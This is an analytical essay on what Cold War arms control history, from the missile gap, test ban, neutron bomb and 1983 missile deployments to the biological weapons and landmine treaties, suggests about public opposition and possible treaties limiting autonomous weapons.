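A government that decides whether to refrain by estimating *q*, the chance that the adversary will field autonomous weapons, can make a serious mistake if the estimate is wrong. The best-known American example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA predicted in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 of them by 1960, and Air Force intelligence predicted 500. By early 1960 the CIA had lowered its forecast for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union actually deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at four, while the Air Force had claimed the Soviet Union might have hundreds. The United States put its first intercontinental missile into service months before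 the Soviet Union did, and never had fewer of them during this period.

Much of the error came from politicians comparing the number of missiles that analysts thought the Soviet Union could build with the number that the United States planned to build. Until January 1960, the Pentagon did not estimate what the Soviet Union probably would do. High estimates also helped the Air Force, which wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who was campaigning for president against the party in power. They helped Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

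The CIA has defended its analysts. Its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls their estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and an internal 1968 paper, in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, says the estimates contributed to the crisis but "did not cause it". President Eisenhower, who had access to secret reconnaissance, was never as alarmed as his critics.

The example with political costs of 2 and 0.5 shows how such an error could matter. If the true chance that the adversary will field is 40%, the democracy expects 1.8 points from refraining and 1.4 from fielding, so it should refrain. If its intelligence services report 80%, refraining seems to be worth 0.6 and fielding 0.8, so it fields and loses an expected 0.4 of a point. An adversary that would have held back may then field in reply, which will seem to confirm the inflated estimate.

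The same pressures exist today. Companies that sell AI weapons also advise governments about the threat, and armies display their new drones at parades. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate them, for fear of investing too little. Better photographs from aircraft and satellites eventually corrected estimates of the missile gap. But a photograph cannot show whether a drone needs a pilot, because autonomy may be no more than a box that somebody ticks on a screen, as Altmann and Sauer put it.

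Governments also underestimate their adversaries. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the CIA thought it likely. The missile gap is a reason to ask whether a warning describes weapons that an adversary has fielded, is likely to field, or could conceivably build, but it doesn't justify assuming that Russia and China are behind.

### Bargaining with tied hands

Public opposition might still help a government by strengthening its position in negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account of how a constraint can do this, describes a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away, and a seller who understands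 this has to accept his offer. Schelling thought governments could do something similar by stirring up "a public opinion that permits no concessions".

Putnam developed the idea with the win-set, the set of agreements that a negotiator could get approved at home. A negotiator with a small win-set can say that he would like to accept a deal but could never persuade his voters to support it. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, the US secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the text. The danger, which Schelling also saw, is deadlock, because no agreement is possible if both sides' win-sets shrink until they no longer overlap.

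Schelling's idea doesn't transfer easily to autonomous weapons. His buyer is strong because he can walk away. In arms talks, walking away means building the weapons, which an opposed public does not want. Putnam reasons that people who would lose little if talks failed are the hardest to satisfy. Voters who dread an arms race would lose a lot, so they would probably accept almost any treaty, even a weak one, and an adversary that knows this can demand more. Humphreys accordingly describes Schelling's idea as one about "hawkish domestic constituencies". *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) argues that hawks have more leverage over an existing agreement because they can credibly threaten to leave "when a dove could not". It also finds that this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both sides.

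Voters who oppose fielding autonomous weapons first but would support fielding them in response are more useful to a negotiator. Their views make both a promise not to go first and a threat to follow an adversary believable. The political costs of 2 and 0.5 in the example assume voters like these. American polls suggest that many people think this way, and foreign governments can read those polls. Schelling observed that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in how far public opinion can bind them. A Chinese promise of restraint would have no comparable public behind it, so Beijing might find an American promise easier to believe than Washington would find a Chinese one. But Chinese officials might doubt an American promise because a Pentagon memorandum calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future".

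Evidence that constraints at home help negotiators comes mostly from trade and European politics. Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to institutions that limit what its negotiators may concede. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied negotiations over an EU treaty and found that moderately divided governments did best, while highly divided ones did poorly. According to *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, the more constrained side can get the better deal when both sides face constraints, but the opposite can happen if the negotiators are uncertain about each other. Such uncertainty would be hard to avoid in talks about secret weapons software.

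American negotiators would also have trouble guaranteeing that the United States would ratify a treaty they had agreed to. Ratification needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks its word because it cannot get a deal approved at home. Russia or China would have to consider whether 67 senators would support the treaty, no matter how many American voters wanted it.

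## What does the history of nuclear weapons show?

Western protesters changed nuclear policy several times during the Cold War, but they rarely got what they asked for. They helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and helped keep the neutron bomb out of Europe. They failed to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in 1983, and historians still disagree about whether the protests or the deployment did more to produce the 1987 treaty that abolished those missiles. These three disputes are a fairly good guide to how voters and governments behave when an armed adversary can ignore its own citizens, but a poor guide to whether a treaty could control autonomous weapons, which are cheaper, easier to hide and far less frightening than nuclear ones.

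The Soviet Union allowed little public opposition to its policies. In the early 1980s, an official of the Soviet Peace Committee said that "public opinion and official opinion are the same in our society". The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who opposed the arms race, spent years in internal exile. Ford (2025) argues in *Struggling with The Bomb* that protest against nuclear weapons put pressure on democracies but very little on dictatorships, so it risked helping the dictatorships. The same argument is made about public opposition to autonomous weapons.

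Ford, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, is not a neutral judge of peace movements. Neither is his main opponent, the historian Lawrence Wittner, who credits the protesters with most nuclear arms agreements. Wittner's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013) relies heavily on officials' admissions that public pressure influenced them.

### The campaign against nuclear testing

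In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Protesters wanted the tests to stop, and many saw ending them as a first step towards abolishing the bombs. Marches by Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew as many as 150,000 people. The main American groups were the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and, from 1961, Women Strike for Peace.

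President Eisenhower was not keen on a test ban, but according to Wittner he told weapons scientists in 1957 that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, this put Washington under great political pressure. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing later that year without signing a treaty.

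The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in the autumn of 1961. Nobody in Moscow could organise a march against the decision, and a Soviet scientist defended it at an international meeting in London. The American secretary of state warned President Kennedy of a "serious political reaction" if the United States followed. The United States soon resumed underground tests, but Kennedy waited nearly eight months before allowing tests in the atmosphere. The government that answered to voters held back longer, as Ford would expect. The wait did little harm, because the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

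The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the American and Soviet governments a new reason to agree on a test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins also helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new talks, and the Soviet government broadcast all of it in translation. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections on each other's territory, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August.

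Kennedy told aides that getting the Partial Test Ban Treaty through the Senate would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to the thesis *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*. Senators approved it by 80 votes to 19, far more than the two thirds it needed. But the nuclear powers moved their tests underground, as the Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) notes, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. With the fallout gone, most of the public lost interest and the movement shrank.

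Two of Kennedy's senior advisers shared Wittner's view that protest produced the treaty. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed that it "was achieved primarily by world opinion". Jerome Wiesner, the White House science adviser, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for persuading Kennedy. Ford replies that American leaders accepted a ban only once it suited them. By then they could test underground and detect Soviet cheating, and some advisers believed that the Soviet Union needed more open-air tests to fix a fault in its hydrogen bomb.

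In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf (2018) takes a position between the two. He concludes that protesters can force a subject onto the agenda and help a president win ratification, but have little influence on the details of a treaty. The 1963 test ban treaty fits this conclusion well. Eisenhower had preferred other proposals, so protest is a good explanation for why his government gave priority to limits on testing. Military interests and the dispute over inspections explain why the treaty still allowed underground tests.

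Soviet leaders had self-interested motives for supporting a test ban. A Soviet foreign ministry memo recommended test bans as a way of "increasing pressure on the USA and England", and Soviet leaders probably also wanted to hinder China's bomb programme. Even Wittner has called Soviet support for a ban largely shrewd propaganda. Yet the Soviet Union never tested in the atmosphere again. It had its own reasons for keeping the treaty, and other countries would easily have noticed a violation.

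### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen warhead that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, and American planners wanted to put neutron warheads on short-range missiles and artillery shells in West Germany. The radiation would kill tank crews, while the smaller blast would spare more of the surrounding towns. On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* surprised President Carter's White House by reporting that money for a "neutron killer warhead" was in the budget.

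Protesters did not want the United States to build the neutron bomb. Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it "a symbol of the perversion of thought" because it seemed to reflect a belief that buildings mattered more than people. Critics also argued that commanders would be more willing to use a nuclear weapon that did less damage. In August 1977 Americans favoured building it by 44% to 37%, but by 1978 opposition had reached 47%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017). The Dutch defence minister resigned over it in March 1978, the Dutch parliament voted against producing it, and 50,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam.

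This dispute resembles the argument about autonomous weapons more closely than the other two do. NATO already had thousands of nuclear warheads in Europe, and the new ones would have done less damage to the towns around a battlefield, but many people still found them more repellent. That is discouraging for supporters of autonomous weapons who expect better accuracy to settle the moral question.

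Carter wanted the European allies to promise to accept the weapon before he produced it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wanted Carter to decide first, and would take the weapon only if another country on the continent did too. By mid-March 1978 diplomats had found a compromise. The United States would produce the warheads, but would not deploy them if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, a new missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. Carter rejected the compromise. On 7 April he put off production and said that the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

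The Soviet Union did not respond with restraint. It had already proposed a treaty against neutron weapons while refusing to discuss its SS-20 missiles, which its news agency, Tass, said had "no relation" to them. According to *Moscow* (1978), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, Tass also gave Carter no credit for waiting and accused him of preparing Europeans to accept the weapon later. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised not to build neutron bombs and proposed a joint ban. Carter answered that this meant nothing, because nobody was threatening the Soviet Union with huge tank armies. By 1981 the Soviet Union was deploying about one SS-20 a week.

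Ford calls the affair a triumph for Soviet propaganda and reports that Moscow regarded it as one of its most successful covert campaigns since 1945. A 1977 CIA study, quoted in InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*, described communist front groups organising demonstrations from Istanbul to Lima and mixing with genuine protesters. But Moscow had an incentive to believe that a campaign it had paid for worked. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (van Dijk, 2015) used Dutch, German and American records and found that the public's own aversion mattered much more than the propaganda, and more than the Dutch government's reluctance.

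Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, disagrees with both, arguing that Carter put off production because he doubted the weapon was useful, since he feared that any small nuclear strike would grow into a large one. However, Viola also writes that Carter thought the political disadvantages outweighed the military advantages, and many of those disadvantages came from public opposition. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that without the newspaper articles the warheads would have gone to Europe and "nobody would have noticed". He was probably right, since Congress had heard public testimony about the warheads months earlier and hardly anyone had paid attention.

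The neutron bomb therefore shows that public opposition can lead to one-sided restraint, but the restraint was limited. From 1978 the United States built new warheads that technicians could convert into neutron weapons by inserting one part, and Viola found that Carter quietly had the parts made. President Reagan ordered full production in 1981 and kept the weapons in the United States. NATO also kept its older nuclear warheads in Germany. The dispute probably benefited the Soviet Union more by dividing the allies than by weakening their defences.

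It also deprived NATO of a possible bargaining chip, though perhaps not a valuable one. Britain's defence secretary had doubted that Moscow would give up anything for a weapon the West had not yet built. A democracy that gave up autonomous weapons today could fall back on older weapons, as NATO could, but jamming might make its piloted drones useless. Nothing comparable had happened to NATO's older warheads.

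### The missiles of 1983

After the neutron bomb affair, allied leaders needed to prove that they could still agree on a nuclear weapon. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe from 1983 to counter the SS-20, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Wittner (2003) shows in *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* that the protest movement had begun to revive before this decision. EBSCO's *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons* lists the campaign against the neutron bomb as one reason it became easier to mobilise people.

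European protesters wanted NATO to cancel the deployment. The Krefeld Appeal, a petition asking the West German government to withdraw its support, had 1.5 million signatures by late 1981, according to Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability*. Some groups also opposed the SS-20. American protesters mostly supported a "freeze", an agreement by both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people attended a rally in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

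In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would deploy no missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner reports that European governments under pressure from protesters had pushed for an offer, and that officials such as Margaret Thatcher went along because they expected Moscow to refuse, which it did. In the autumn of 1983 about five million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons, but the West German parliament still approved the deployment by 286 votes to 226, and the first missiles arrived. Earlier that year, West German and British voters had elected governments that favoured the missiles. Many people evidently disliked the missiles but did not let this decide their vote.

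The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived and returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became leader. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defence. He told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion in the world". That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

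Ford argues that the treaty came about "not because of anti-nuclear protest, but despite it". If NATO had given in to the protesters, the Soviet Union would have kept its SS-20s and the West would have had nothing to trade for them. As a criticism of what the protesters demanded, this is hard to rebut, because cancelling the deployment would have removed Moscow's main reason to make concessions.

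Wittner's claims about what the protesters caused are better supported. Without the protesters, NATO might never have made the offer that became the treaty. When Gorbachev accepted it, some Western officials wanted to back out, but Reagan's secretary of state thought a reversal would be "political dynamite". Gorbachev also met campaigners often and took some of their advice, for example by halting Soviet nuclear tests at the suggestion of an American cardiologist who led an international doctors' group.

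Knopf makes a smaller claim, that the freeze movement never got its own proposal adopted but made Reagan start arms talks sooner than he had planned. In an earlier statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), Knopf found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek such talks. Ford objects that Knopf pays too little attention to events abroad, and that the talks on long-range missiles that led to a 1972 agreement began when there was little protest. The first objection is stronger, because frightening events abroad can lead to both protests and arms talks without either causing the other.

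The most plausible account of the treaty is that protest shaped the Western offer and deployment made it worth accepting, but a deal still had to wait for a Soviet leader who wanted one. Neither the missiles nor the protests can explain the treaty alone. When the missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviet Union first responded by leaving the talks. The protests were at their largest that year and won no concession from Moscow. Historians are unlikely to agree on how much protest, deployment and the change of leader each mattered, because they cannot know what would have happened without Gorbachev.

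The dispute also complicates the finding that Americans become more willing to build military AI when pollsters mention foreign programmes. Ford quotes Wittner's concession that disarmament loses its appeal as people feel more threatened. But the largest protests of the Cold War came while the Soviet Union was deploying SS-20s and fighting in Afghanistan, and Ford also writes that rising nuclear tension tends to produce protest. A real arms race can make some people want to catch up with the adversary and others want to end the race. A survey question that mentions a foreign programme in half a sentence may mainly capture the first reaction.

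Ford's claim that protest has no effect on dictatorships also needs qualification. Soviet citizens had almost no influence on Soviet weapons, but Western campaigners had some influence on Gorbachev. His predecessors had heard the same campaigners and treated them mainly as useful for propaganda, so this influence depended on who led the Soviet Union.

### How deep is the nuclear taboo?

Protesters in these disputes tried to change what governments tested, built and deployed. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that the protest movement also helped to create a taboo against using nuclear weapons, a shared belief that a country must not use one even where it would be useful. In a passage that Allison and colleagues quote, she writes that people have come to see nuclear weapons as "abhorrent and unacceptable weapons of mass destruction". No country has used one in war since 1945,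 and Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons hope for a similar taboo. But the nuclear taboo is against using the weapons, and states that observe it have kept large arsenals. Even a strong taboo on autonomous weapons might leave armies free to build and store them.

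Several experiments suggest that the American public's commitment to the nuclear taboo is shallow. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. When the conventional strike had the same chance, about one person in five preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45%, about half did. Many who objected to the nuclear strike had a practical fear more than a moral one, that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States.

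In a 2017 survey experiment, Sagan and Valentino told respondents that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that the war that followed had reached a stalemate. The United States could continue its invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of Iranian civilians it would kill.

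| Alternative to the invasion | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| A nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| A nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | 48% |

About six in ten said they would approve if the president ordered the strike that killed 2 million. The first two rows differ by about 11 points, which is roughly how much the word "nuclear" mattered when the death toll stayed the same.

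Charli Carpenter, who had objected to Horowitz's leading questions about autonomous weapons, made a similar complaint about these studies. In a 2021 article, she and two colleagues argued that survey experiments can prime Americans to support war crimes. Telling respondents that an atrocity will save 20,000 soldiers, without telling them anything about the law, pushes them toward approving it.

Allison and colleagues found a stronger aversion. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to each judge twenty possible strikes, shown in pairs, on a Chinese or Russian arms factory during a conflict with Japan. In this conjoint experiment, they randomly varied the weapon, the enemy, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") to estimate how much each feature affected approval. The table gives these effects on a five-point approval scale.

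| Feature of the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

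Cyber weapons' small lead over conventional ones could be due to chance. Allison and colleagues call the number of deaths the strongest influence on opinion, and respondents said the same when asked. But on this measure, changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear reduced approval more than raising the death toll from the lowest level to the highest. Even when a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and the alternative had only a 65% chance, 76% of respondents chose the alternative.

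The scenarios probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier experiments. China and Russia could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, unlike al-Qaeda and Iran. The 2023 survey also offered a wider choice of weapons, and respondents did not have to weigh the strike against the lives of American soldiers. The taboo looks strong when people have other options but weak when keeping to it would mean the deaths of their own troops. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* concludes that such norms don't always prevent a controversial use of force but make it more politically damaging.

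Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons among the six types they tested and left them to future research, so their place in this ranking is unknown. In the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, roughly six in ten respondents chose an autonomous drone once the piloted one was modestly more likely to hit civilians. Only 24% of respondents in the 2023 survey chose a nuclear strike that was much more likely to succeed. The comparison is rough because the two experiments tested different advantages, but it suggests that Americans' attitudes toward autonomous weapons are closer to their attitudes toward cluster munitions than to their attitudes toward nuclear bombs.

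### An "Oppenheimer moment"?

Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and later argued for international control of them. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the arrival of autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and asked governments to agree on rules, as Oppenheimer had after the war. Alexander Karp of Palantir had used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in the *New York Times* in 2023 with the wartime bomb project in mind, arguing that the United States should build AI weapons before its adversaries did.

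In a 2015 open letter, AI researchers called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, but predicted that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they require no rare or expensive materials. If the researchers were right, the nuclear precedent is weakest on how many people can make the weapon, which is the question that matters most for a treaty.

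The most obvious difference between nuclear and autonomous weapons is destructive power. One nuclear warhead can destroy a city, while a typical attack drone destroys a vehicle or a room. Fear of annihilation brought large crowds onto the streets in the 1950s and 1980s, and no demonstration against autonomous weapons has come near that size. Some analysts argue that a large enough swarm of armed drones should count as a weapon of mass destruction. Until a swarm kills on that scale, campaigners will probably have to rely on opposition that many people share but few feel strongly about.

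Weapons that are expensive to make tend to have fewer makers. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large and expensive plants to produce, and only nine states have one. An autonomous drone needs an airframe, a camera, a small computer and software, and many states and private companies can already build one. The United States and the Soviet Union could abolish a class of missile in 1987 because together they owned nearly all of those missiles. No two governments could do the same for autonomous drones, though an agreement among the largest armies could still limit the largest arsenals.

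Civilian uses make both nuclear technology and the software in autonomous weapons harder to control, but the problem is more manageable for nuclear power because international inspectors can weigh uranium and seal the rooms that hold it. Software that recognises vehicles runs in cars, cameras and farm machines, and a programmer can copy it in seconds. A government that tried to control it as strictly as uranium would damage a large part of its own economy.

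Limits on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by watching missiles being destroyed and monitoring a factory on each side from outside. Looking at a drone would reveal little, because its autonomy may be only a software setting. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is a better comparison, because negotiators left out underground tests when they could not agree on how to check them. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons may likewise find that they can agree only on limits that outsiders can observe, such as what a weapon is allowed to target or how long it may operate.

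Fear of retaliation also restrains governments that have nuclear weapons. A government that uses one risks losing its own cities, so it has a reason to hold back even without a taboo or a treaty. An autonomous drone that destroys a tank doesn't provoke retaliation on that scale, and the victim may not know whether a person approved the attack. This difference also undermines part of Karp's comparison, because a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy for decades without being used, while armies are buying drones to use in battle, as they already do in Ukraine.

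Finally, a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so everyone would know if a country broke the taboo. Each year without an explosion makes the record longer and the first violation more shocking. Autonomous weapons have no such record, since armed forces have used simple kinds for decades and have reportedly begun to use newer ones. Human control over them is also a matter of degree. Campaigners would need to defend a narrower and clearer line, such as a ban on machines that hunt people. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one such line, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

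Some lessons from the Cold War depend very little on these differences. Protesters had much more influence on which subjects governments discussed than on what governments agreed to. This was true of fallout, which harmed everybody, as well as of the neutron bomb, which had harmed nobody. It is reasonable to expect the same of autonomous weapons. People may also reject a weapon even when it does less damage, as they did with the neutron bomb.

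The test ban suggests that an adversary can keep an agreement without being sincere or answering to its own public. But Moscow kept the ban at a time when other countries could detect a violation from far away, and nobody has found a comparable way to tell whether a drone is autonomous.

The lesson of the 1987 INF Treaty is the hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. Those who credit NATO's missile deployment for the treaty would advise democracies to build autonomous weapons first and trade them away later. NATO's missiles were worth trading because inspectors could watch them being crushed and burned. But a government can delete software in front of inspectors and keep a copy, so an adversary would have little reason to give anything up in return.

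## Can a ban hold if adversaries stay out or cheat?

A ban can last for decades after an adversary has rejected or broken it, provided the countries that keep it do not badly want the weapon. Democracies kept the 1972 ban on biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme, and they lost no battle because of it. But five NATO members near Russia left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, with little opposition in their parliaments. Autonomous weapons are closer to landmines in military usefulness, and inspectors would find them harder to check. No treaty covers them yet, and in November 2026, 128 states agreed only to spend two more years drafting an "instrument" that might not be binding.

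### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Public opinion was part of the background. Americans were protesting against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an army site in Utah that tested nerve agents. But Nixon's advisers also had military reasons for giving up biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Germs also take days to work and depend on the weather, and poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

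The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked alongside military laboratories. Together they employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions the next year but could not prove them. Western governments learned the scale of the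 programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The cheating did not harm the complying countries on the battlefield, because the Soviet Union never used these weapons against them. Matching the Soviet programme would not have protected them, because American anthrax bombs cannot stop smallpox. Vaccines, masks and detectors can help, and the convention allows them all. But the complying countries ran a serious risk without knowing it. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, so a growing share of its population had no immunity to a virus that Soviet factories were producing. If deterrence had failed, the death toll could have been enormous.

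The lack of inspections also fed Soviet suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by passing false information through double agents. The United States still rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Any inspection of military software would face the same two objections.

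The biological weapons case is therefore reassuring only about weapons that few commanders want, and armies are already ordering drones by the thousand. An army with nuclear weapons can do without biological ones, but no government could credibly threaten a nuclear strike in response to an enemy drone choosing its own target.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison. They are useful in ordinary battles, and they count as simple autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. By the early 1990s they were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. Campaigners first sought a ban through the CCW. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict how armies use mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but Russia, China and the United States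 refused to join.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines achieved a lot even though the United States and Russia stayed out. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and they destroyed over 55 million mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 3,500 in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, while Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine. Public disapproval evidently influenced the United States much more than it influenced Russia.

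On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland announced the same plan two weeks later. Its border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, and mines can slow an invader where a small army has few troops. All five governments could also point out that Russia had never accepted the ban.

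| | Vote in parliament | For | Against | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 66 | 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 107 | 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 81 | 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 157 | 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 25 June 2025 | 413 | 15 | 20 February 2026 |

Altogether, 824 legislators voted to leave and 48 to stay. Public opinion is less well documented. Finnish media polls before the vote pointed to more support for leaving than staying, and the lopsided votes suggest that politicians in all five countries did not expect voters to punish them.

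The states that left may never have been strongly committed to the mine ban treaty. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, after years of reluctance from their militaries. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, and its foreign minister argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. A threatening neighbour therefore makes withdrawal more likely, but not inevitable.

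In July 2025 Ukraine went further than the mine ban treaty permits by declaring that it was suspending its obligations. Under the treaty, a member that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until the war ends, a rule meant for the time when leaving is most tempting. Ukraine had already accepted American anti-personnel mines in 2024.

Lithuania left the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its parliament voted 103 to 1 to leave on 18 July 2024, and the exit took effect on 6 March 2025. No country had left the treaty before. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out an effective weapon that Russia uses. Poland, Finland, Latvia and Estonia had never joined the treaty.

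This is the closest case of democracies dropping a humanitarian commitment because of an adversary, and it should somewhat reassure people who worry that public opposition leaves a country defenceless. The five countries lost money and time through their restraint. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015 and now has to replace them. But all five countries noticed the danger and left legally, on six months' notice, before anyone attacked them. In the earlier ten-year example, a democracy that could follow within six years removed the adversary's reason to go first.

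Catching up would be harder with autonomous weapons than with mines. Mines are old technology, and a factory can start making them again fairly quickly. Software that finds targets needs combat data, testing and trained crews, and a country that had avoided it for twenty years could not acquire these in six months. A country under a ban could shorten the delay by buying drones that need a person's approval to attack and continuing to research how to remove that requirement. A treaty that also banned the research would rule this out.

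### UN talks and votes since 2014

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW in 2014, and a formal group of experts started work in 2017. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in November 2023, CCW members told the group to "consider and formulate", by consensus, parts of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

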